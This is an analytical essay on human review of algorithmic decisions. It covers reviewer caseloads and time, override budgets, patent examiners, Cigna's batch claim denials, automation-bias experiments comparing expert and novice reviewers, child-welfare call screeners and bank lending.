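An organization that wants consistency could check cases where staff agree with the system as well as cases where they disagree. In the version of IPIC for sharing details with other agencies, managers already sample both accepted and rejected recommendations. This catches caseworkers who reject recommendations out of sympathy and can also catch those who accept everything.

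The defence is strongest where wrongly overruling the system would do more harm than wrongly agreeing with it. This could justify closer checks before someone is moved from an ankle tag to a handheld device, although the device still tracks them, and keeping a tag on an ill person can also do harm. At the benefits agency, the same reasoning favours closer checks on agreeing with the system. If a caseworker wrongly overrules a flag, the agency overpays for a while and can try to recover the money. If a caseworker wrongly confirms one, a claimant may be unable to pay the rent, yet confirming is the only one of these decisions a caseworker can make alone.

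## How caseload and time limit review

Even a caseworker who is free to disagree with the system needs time to find out whether a flag is wrong. Part of the argument about the benefits agency is that the volume of outputs pushes reviewing down the hierarchy, and that the people who end up reviewing lack the time to do it properly. Both claims can largely be tested with simple arithmetic.

### Minutes per flag

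Suppose each of the agency's five caseworkers has 120 hours a month for reviewing. Together they have 600 hours for 12,000 flags, or three minutes a flag. A director who could spare ten hours a month would have three seconds a flag. A proper check might mean opening the claimant's file, comparing wage records and sometimes phoning an employer. If that takes 12 minutes on average, the agency needs 20 caseworkers to check every flag this way. With five, it can properly check a quarter of them.

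In general, if *n* reviewers each have *H* hours to review *V* outputs, the average time per output in minutes is

*t* = 60*nH*/*V*.

If a proper check takes *m* minutes, the reviewers can check at most *t*/*m* of the outputs, and checking all of them would take *Vm*/(60*H*) reviewers.

At this volume the director cannot review the claims, so that part of the argument about hierarchy holds for any large system. But the formula doesn't determine the reviewers' rank. An organization could hire 20 senior reviewers, or keep a few and have them spend less time on each case.

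The formula also treats all flags alike. If 80 percent of them take one minute to check and the rest take 11 minutes, the average is three minutes and five caseworkers are enough. But the caseworkers would have to recognize the hard flags quickly, and some wrong flags, such as the care assistant's, look easy.

Batching can also save time. If one employer's payroll error causes 300 flags, a single phone call may settle them all. Sampling can save even more time. Checking 400 random flags takes 80 hours and gives the system's error rate to within about five percentage points. That would help the director but not claimants outside the sample.

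Disagreeing takes time, so the more errors caseworkers report, the less time they have to look for others. If they propose an override for one flag in ten and each proposal takes five extra minutes, they spend 100 of their 600 hours on proposals and have two and a half minutes left to examine each flag. The team leader receives 1,200 proposals a month and has 120 hours to consider them, or six minutes each.

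### Overrides as a limited budget

Reviewers who can disagree only a limited number of times must choose when to do it. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) built a mathematical model of this choice and compared it with records from homelessness services in St. Louis.

In the model, a caseworker can override a default rule a fixed number of times over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households arrive and one place is available. The rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. If the other household would benefit more, overriding the rule raises total welfare by an amount Δ. The caseworker sees Δ and decides whether to use an override now or save it.

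The best strategy is to override only if

Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *τ* is the number of periods left, including the current one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from that point on. The right-hand side is what an override would be worth if the caseworker saved it.

Suppose a caseworker has two days and one override left. Each day the gain from overriding is 0 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter and 20 with probability one quarter. Saving the override for tomorrow is worth 6 on average, so the caseworker should use it today for a gain of 20 but not for a gain of 4, even though the default is the worse choice in both cases. Tomorrow the caseworker should use it for either gain, because there is no later day to save it for.

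Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the rate at which an ideal caseworker overrides doesn't depend on how large the gains are overall. If every gain in the example were ten times larger, the value of waiting would be too, and the caseworker would make the same choices. The rate depends instead on how the gains are spread out. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, the caseworker should wait for the cases where an override would prevent one. Waiting has little value when the gains are all similar, so the caseworker should then override early and routinely.

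The St. Louis records cover 2008 to 2014 and concern the same choice as *Discretionary Trees*, between emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers had no official recommendation, so Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed one by training a decision tree to predict placements from 34 household characteristics, with at most four questions per household. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override, so overrides here are departures from the caseworkers' usual pattern rather than from advice they had received.

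They found that caseworkers tended to override the prediction in favor of the type of housing where more places had opened. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers moved a household down to shelter against the prediction were 19 percent lower. The odds that they moved one up to transitional housing were 10 percent higher, though this result was only marginally significant. When more places opened in shelters, caseworkers moved more households down and fewer up. The overall override rate hardly changed.

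Overrides also tended to come early in the week and the fiscal year. The odds were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. The model predicts early use if gains are similar in size. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, for instance if households that waited all weekend arrive on Monday with more complicated problems.

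The timing results have another weakness as evidence for the model. They are statistically clear for moves down to shelter but not for moves up to transitional housing, the overrides that the model treats as limited. The finding about freed places is more convincing, although it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers put people where there is room.

Overrides depend on the resources available as well as on the reviewer's judgment of the case. The same household might get a different placement depending on who had moved out that week. A reviewer may disagree with a recommendation but let it stand to save effort for a worse one. In the benefits agency, the scarce resources are the caseworkers' hours and the team leader's willingness to overrule the system. If there are fewer overrides in the last week of the month, the system may have improved, or the caseworkers may have run out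 of time.

### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

The St. Louis data cannot isolate the effect of time. Promotions at the US patent office come closer to an experiment, because examiners get less time for each application as they rise in rank. Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by 10 to 15 percent, and examiners at the highest level have about half as long as those at the lowest. The average is 19 hours per application.

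Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, summarized on the patent law blog Written Description (2014), had shown that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Experience might make examiners more confident that an invention deserves a patent, examiners who like granting patents might stay longer, or senior examiners might be short of time. Comparing senior and junior examiners cannot separate these explanations.

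*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) instead follows individual examiners through a series of promotions. This rules out differences between examiners who stay and those who leave as an explanation. It also helps separate the effect of time from that of experience, because experience builds gradually while the time allowed per application drops at each promotion. If an examiner's decisions change abruptly at that point, lost time is the more likely cause. Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotions, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them.

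The effect seems to be large. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), an article in the patent trade press, reports figures that Frakes and Wasserman drew from 1.4 million applications. Examiners at GS-14, a senior grade on the federal pay scale, had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those at GS-7. The two professors also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The first figure, as reported, compares ranks, so it may reflect differences in experience as well as time. The second is a projection, since the office has not doubled any examiner's time.

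The design has limits. A promotion can also change other things, such as an examiner's confidence or how closely a supervisor checks the work. And a higher grant rate does not by itself mean more mistakes. To conclude that rushed examiners grant invalid patents, Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average.

Time pressure probably pushes reviewers towards whichever result the rules do not require them to justify. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, and Frakes and Wasserman point out that an examiner with too little time may therefore do a limited review and grant a patent they should have refused. Lack of time favours the applicant there. In the benefits agency it would favour the system, because a caseworker needs reasons to dispute a flag but none to confirm it.

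The problem affects senior staff as well as junior staff. The patent office gives its most senior examiners the least time, presumably because it expects them to work faster. They may well work faster, but the rise in grants suggests that their experience didn't fully make up for the cuts in time.

### Physicians who signed denials in batches

If a law requires a qualified professional to decide, an organization cannot give the work to clerks when the volume grows. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, the reviewers are medical directors, who are physicians employed by the company. They have the training and authority that, according to the argument about the benefits agency, reviewers often lack.

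Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that examined internal records and interviewed former employees in 2023, it works like this:

1. A doctor treats a patient and bills Cigna, using one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether Cigna's list accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
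3. If the codes don't match, the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial.
4. The medical director signs denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the same denials would have taken 15,000 hours, which is two months of work for about 63 doctors with 120 review hours a month each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

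The process made cheap claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without looking at them. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

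Cigna disputes much of this account. Cigna (2023) said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that the resulting denials are less than 1 percent of its claims. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, that medical directors review the rest, and that they have no incentive to deny them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. They said medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

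The 94 percent figure suggests that PxDx mostly speeds up payment, but it doesn't measure how carefully doctors review the remaining claims. Cigna's stronger argument is that its coverage policy may decide the claim. If the policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can see a mismatch at a glance. But a doctor who only confirms that two codes don't match adds almost nothing to the software's check. If ProPublica's description is right, this was *nominal review*, in which the company recorded a review that could not have changed the outcome.

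A reviewer who only glances at the codes can miss that a test was necessary, as one patient's case shows. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. The second doctor had also looked at the records, so more time was evidently not enough on its own to produce the right decision.

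### What the courts have decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The judge held that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

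The patients also relied on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law sets no minimum review time, but the judge treated time as relevant, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx after Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the process on their bills.

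The ruling matters beyond Cigna because it bears on state laws on physician review. ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, overrides many state laws that affect workplace health plans. Judge Drozd decided that it did not expressly override California's law, because that law regulates insurance by stopping people from buying cheaper cover under which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides what is medically necessary. Other states have different rules. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who merely approved the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible.

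In August 2026 the two sides in the case were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They asked the court to let them argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger group. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing in Connecticut over PxDx.

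At Cigna, physicians kept doing the reviews, but they spent less time on each case, if the reported figures are roughly right. They did not open some patients' files, so their seniority could not help those patients. The case is a counterexample to the claim that high volume shifts review to lower-ranking staff.

### When it makes sense not to check everything

A critic could object that none of this proves anyone was reviewing badly. Reviewers have limited time, and giving every case the same few minutes may waste most of that time. Mark Lemley argued similarly that because few patents ever matter commercially, the patent office can reasonably leave close scrutiny to the courts that hear disputes about those few.

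The benefits agency shows how strong the objection can be. Suppose one flag in ten is wrong, which makes 1,200 a month, and a 12-minute check always reveals the error. A three-minute look reveals one error in five. Suppose also that 3,000 flags concern people with irregular earnings, and that 30 percent of those are wrong. The same 600 hours would then produce very different results:

| How the caseworkers spend 600 hours | Wrong flags they catch |
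|---|---|
| Three minutes on every flag | 240 |
| Twelve minutes on 3,000 random flags | 300 |
| Twelve minutes on the 3,000 flags for people with irregular earnings | 900 |

A reviewer should start with the cases where *pdh*/*m* is highest. Here *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *h* the harm from leaving it uncorrected and *m* the minutes a check takes.

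This works only if reviewers know roughly where the errors are. The system's confidence may be a poor guide, because a system can be most confident when it is badly wrong. For example, the care assistant's double payment might make an overpayment look almost certain. The agency could test its guess by spending 60 of the 600 hours on 300 flags chosen at random from the other 9,000. If the guess is right, it should find about ten errors among them. Finding 40 would mean it has been concentrating on the wrong flags.

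Someone must also be able to correct the errors that reviewers miss, at a reasonable cost. Frakes and Wasserman answered Lemley in a later paper, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. IPWatchdog reports their conclusion that waiting for courts to invalidate bad patents costs society far more than examining applications properly would, though it rejects the premise that bad patents are a serious problem. At Cigna, the later check was an appeal, and the company expected only 5 percent of patients to file one.

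Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, explained that reviewing some claims cost more than paying them. That is a good reason to pay cheap claims unread, but a much weaker reason to deny them unread, because the patient may then bear the cost of an error. The benefits agency could likewise favour the claimant by continuing payments until someone has checked the flag.

Reviewers may also get worse at checking if they do less of it. The social psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, productivity targets and a helpful system can make it rational for an individual reviewer to rely on the AI. But Spatola reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. A policy of checking only a few cases could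 therefore become less effective over time, even if the cases were chosen the same way.

Selective review is easier to defend if the organization chooses it openly. In the example, 9,000 flags a month would take effect unchecked. If those flags stopped people's payments in the EU, they would probably count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the agency would need a legal basis for them. Caseworkers who quietly skim three flags in four make much the same choice, but all 12,000 flags would be logged as human-reviewed.

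## Whether senior reviewers do better than junior ones

The fourth claim in the argument about the benefits agency is that hurried or powerless reviewers miss errors that the named overseer had a duty to catch. This claim is much weaker if the director would miss the same errors. Recent experiments suggest that training in the subject partly protects reviewers from a system's mistakes, but they offer little evidence that rank does.

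### Four things that "senior" can mean

A senior reviewer may have a higher rank, more expertise in the subject, more knowledge of the individual case or more familiarity with the AI system. One person rarely ranks highest on all four. The benefits agency's director outranks everyone but has never opened the care assistant's file. A caseworker with 15 years in the job may know the rules on irregular earnings better than the director does. A new recruit who spent a month testing the system may know best which of its flags to distrust.

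Most experiments compare people by years of experience or stage of training, which mixes expertise with rank. Such comparisons are also rare relative to the amount of research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found concerns about patient safety in 31 of 140 studies, but only three of them suggested that vulnerability to wrong advice differs by role and experience.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

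The clearest recent evidence that expertise helps comes from breast imaging. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 doctors training as radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Each doctor read 15 invented imaging reports and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Every report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong.

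Wrong AI estimates barely affected the ten advanced trainees, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The ten early-stage trainees made far fewer correct choices, and on cancers their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. Even when trainees classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, about 19 percent of the time they still followed the AI in choosing what to do.

Experience gave less protection in a larger Swedish study. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 pictures of eardrums for 30 seconds each (*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 2025). The participants then saw the pictures again with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Three of the 21 suggestions were wrong, and the system did not exist.

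In Hedman and colleagues' study, the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three pictures fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. They still did better than the students, mainly because they had started from a higher level.

These results refine an older finding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

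| Study | Comparison | Least experienced, percent correct | Most experienced, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right AI estimate, then wrong one | 77 → 45 | 91 → 89 |
| Hedman and colleagues | No AI, then wrong AI, on the same pictures | 35 → 17 | 56 → 36 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right suggestion, then wrong one | 80 → 20 | 82 → 46 |

In the mammography study, the groups were almost equally accurate unless the suggestions were wrong. An organization that compares its reviewers while the system is working well could therefore conclude that expertise makes no difference.

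Whether experience helps may also depend on the kind of error the AI makes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. A false alarm points to a particular spot, so an expert can look there and recognize a harmless variation.

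Evidence from outside medicine is similar. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on judgments about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. The groups did not differ significantly when neither saw AI advice, so tutors seem to have been better at resisting the AI. Their advantage was no longer statistically clear when the AI explained its verdict with written reasons alone.

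### When experts reject good advice

Experts can be worse than novices at accepting good advice, which is as much a part of a reviewer's job as resisting wrong advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to reject even superior recommendations, while novices tended to follow poor ones.

A Korean hospital study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing whether rank matters. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed the same images three months later with help from an AI system that was right about the main diagnosis 95 percent of the time.

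| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Correct with AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Accepted the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Correct when they rejected the AI's answer | 42% | 47% | 17% |

The professors knew the most but did not do best with the AI, partly because they rejected its answers more often and were usually wrong when they did. Senior residents knew enough to reject its answers selectively. Junior residents were usually wrong when they rejected an answer, so an organization that simply told its junior reviewers to disagree more often might make their decisions worse.

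These figures need caution because three professors are a tiny sample and everyone may have improved between the two sessions. The AI made only about five errors on the main diagnosis, so the study is better evidence of how people treat good advice than of whether they catch bad advice. Still, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* supports the same conclusion. Experts examining images of the esophagus were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agreed with it.

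To see how much this matters, let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrules a fraction *r* of the right ones. The reviewer makes the results more accurate only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose, as before, that 1,200 of the benefits agency's 12,000 flags are wrong, but that caseworkers can override the system themselves. Junior caseworkers catch 30 percent of the wrong flags and mistakenly overrule 1 percent of the right ones, so they correct 360 errors and introduce 108. A team of experts catches 60 percent of the wrong flags but mistakenly overrules 8 percent of the right ones, so it corrects 720 errors and introduces 864. Compared with no review, the junior caseworkers reduce the total number of errors by 252, while the experts increase it by 144.

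The agency might reasonably prefer the experts anyway. Replacing the juniors would prevent 360 more wrongful stops but allow 756 more overpayments. That is worthwhile if one wrongful stop does more harm than 2.1 overpayments, which seems likely if people lose their rent money. But claim 4 is based only on the errors that reviewers miss, so by that measure the experts would be better however much harm their mistaken overrides did.

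*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI reduced accuracy from 51 to 34 percent among non-experts in an art task, and from 51 to 44 percent among professionals in a dermatology task. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap to expertise. In the art task, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, so some people who resist bad advice may distrust advice in general.

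### Familiarity with the system

Someone junior can know more about AI than their superiors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made a judgment, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did in every version of the experiment.

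The cadets' training about AI may explain this, but the researchers did not test that. People who change their answers less often may also be rejecting correct advice. Still, the result gives some reason to consider familiarity with AI separately from rank, because cadets are not yet officers.

Even long use of a system may not teach people where it fails. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions because a run of good advice builds trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In response to the mammography results, the EDPS suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limits. A caseworker who has confirmed flags for years without learning which were wrong has had neither that information nor that training.

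### Professionals with preferences of their own

In hiring and lending, the reviewer's own preferences can matter as much as expertise. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

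1. They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI.
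4. The professionals earned a few euros, depending on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They slightly favoured women without AI. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Human review therefore did not stop the discrimination introduced by the generic AI.

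However, they often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences, so they added human bias without removing the system's bias.

The main results pool people of different ranks, so they don't show whether senior managers would have done better. The 13 participants interviewed saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits the organization's norms. Seniority would not necessarily change this, since senior managers usually answer for the organization's objectives.

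Earlier experiments in the Netherlands by the public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) also cast doubt on the idea that people simply defer to machines. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second study, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

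The 1,345 civil servants in the third study again showed no special deference to the algorithm. They did not show the selective use of advice either. Experience in government might explain this, but the study took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families receiving childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean the result owed more to recent events than to the officials' position.

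### What the call screeners knew

The best evidence that ordinary staff can catch a system's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

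For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, often by replacing details of a family's history with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct score for each of 11,802 referrals and compared it with the score shown and with what the screener did.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent to investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 percent when it was not. Investigators opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited. The screeners had apparently recognized families who needed help.

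Screeners also departed from the tool's recommendation when doing so required approval. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and 43 percent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were less successful with overestimated scores below the top of the scale, and investigated those cases at much the same rate as correctly scored ones.

The screeners had several things that the faulty score lacked:

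- the caller's account of what had happened
- direct access to the county's records, which still held the correct family history
- practice in interpreting those records, because they had done the job before the tool existed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that the screeners had time to inspect the records. The screeners needed information from outside the tool and enough skill to use that information. They did not need to know that the tool was broken or to outrank anyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that new staff who have only worked with the score might not do as well.

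The study has other limits. Nobody assigned wrong scores at random, and many were only slightly wrong. The recalculated score is itself a prediction and may be wrong about a family. The fault was also unusually easy to work around because the correct data was still in another database. If a system has the right data but draws a bad conclusion from it, the reviewer may have nothing better to consult.

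*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines how reviewers use AI recommendations to check requests for court rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

### When a team decides

The Allegheny result partly reflects supervisors' decisions, since they had to approve some of the screeners' departures from the tool. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper, argues that research on human oversight has neglected such arrangements. Hierarchical teams often make decisions about benefits, education and child welfare, so asking whether "the" overseer is senior enough may miss how these decisions are made.

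A senior person's place in the process can matter more than their skill. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency notices 40 percent of wrong flags and the team leader approves 80 percent of the proposals to override them. Together they correct 32 percent. Even a perfect team leader could not raise that above 40 percent, because nobody sends up the other wrong flags. The team leader contributes by stopping mistaken overrides.

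If both instead checked every flag, and either could stop it, they would catch 64 percent of errors, assuming that each independently notices 40 percent. This would take far more time, and the actual share would probably be lower, because two people who read the same recommendation on the same screen are likely to miss many of the same errors.

Agreement can also make people too confident. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice about 65 percent of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams were more likely than usual to abandon a correct one. Skill at quizzes did not predict skill at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, a weak one accepted too much bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance between the two.

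A quiz team has no boss, so the study does not show what happens when a senior person speaks first. But a team leader who sees that both the system and the caseworker marked a claim as overpaid might give their agreement too much weight, particularly if the caseworker only copied the system.

### From the experiment to the quota

A junior caseworker with 2,400 flags a month works under conditions that most of these studies did not reproduce.

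| Study | Who decided | What was at stake | Time | Cost of disagreeing with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 trainee radiologists | No real patient | No limit | None |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students | No real patient | 30 seconds a picture | None |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 ear specialists and trainees | No real patient | Up to a minute; typically 3 seconds | None |
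| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | A few euros | 12 choices in a row | Usually lower pay |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Working call screeners | Real children's safety | Normal working conditions | A supervisor's approval for the highest-risk cases |

People with little training in a subject are especially vulnerable to wrong advice. This is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings, and it appeared in several medical tasks, with and without a time limit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automated advice, so a quota would probably add to the problem. The agency should worry more about a newly hired caseworker who has never assessed irregular earnings than about an experienced one on the same grade.

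The near-immunity of the advanced radiology trainees is less likely to carry over to everyday work. They had 15 cases, no time limit and no queue, and they could disagree without offending anyone. Even when experts have time, they may not use it. The ear specialists had a minute for each image but typically spent three seconds. The examples of patent examiners and Cigna's physicians also show that heavy caseloads affect experts too.

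The exact percentages do not carry over to the workplace either. Depending on the study, researchers made the AI wrong in three of 21 cases, 12 of 40, or half, so that there would be enough errors to study. Errors may be rarer at work, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may not be looking for them. But doctors looking at a single picture lacked the medical history and further tests they would have in a clinic, which might have exposed the error.

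The Allegheny findings apply only to reviewers who can still check information beyond the system's output. Caseworkers are in a similar position to the Allegheny screeners if they can open the wage records, know how to interpret them and have 12 minutes to do so, but not if they have three minutes and a summary screen, even with the wage records one click away.

### What remains of the claim

Reviewers miss errors that a better-prepared person would catch, and the least trained miss the most. That part of claim 4 is well supported, at least in medicine. The evidence does not support the assumption that the person named in the policy would have caught those errors. None of these studies tested someone with the director's combination of high rank, little contact with cases and no special knowledge of the AI.

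It is more defensible to claim that reviewers of any rank miss errors when they lack expertise in the subject, information from outside the system, or the time to use either. Many junior reviewers working under a quota lack at least one of these, and the director would too in their place. For the care assistant, the most useful reviewer would be a caseworker who understands irregular pay and has time to open her wage records.

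## Review in companies and AI laboratories

Caseworkers and call screeners work for public bodies, which may need a new law or a bigger budget before they can change how they make decisions, whereas a company can hire reviewers, pay for expertise or rewrite a procedure within weeks. Cigna's physicians show that highly qualified reviewers can still end up signing off on cases in batches, but one insurer is weak evidence about firms in general. The evidence from banks, law firms, software companies and AI laboratories is more mixed. The best data come from software companies, where rising volume pushed review away from the people who used to do it, but much of it went to other software rather than to junior staff.

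### Traffic lights in German banks

Züger and colleagues studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They began with desk research and a roundtable of 13 experts, then held 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff of the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin. After each round the researchers revised a model of who does what in a lending decision, which looks roughly like this:

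1. The bank's management sets the lending rules, and IT staff build them into the system.
2. A front-desk adviser helps the customer enter their financial details, unless the customer applies online alone.
3. The system combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows a green, yellow or red light.
4. On green, the adviser should generally approve the loan, and on red, reject it.
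5. On yellow, the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who reviews the application individually and can decide largely independently of the system.

The bank's system gives a yellow light to cases it cannot settle and passes them to someone with more expertise and real freedom to decide. The benefits agency has no equivalent, and a claim there goes up to the team leader only if a caseworker objects. Züger and colleagues recommend the bank's arrangement for other complex decisions.

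A bank's system can be confidently wrong. One bank adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered only that he had no income, so someone at the bank had to notice the problem and overrule the result. Advisers can also start a manual process when the entry form has no place for the relevant facts. One bank used this process to give a home loan to parents on parental leave.

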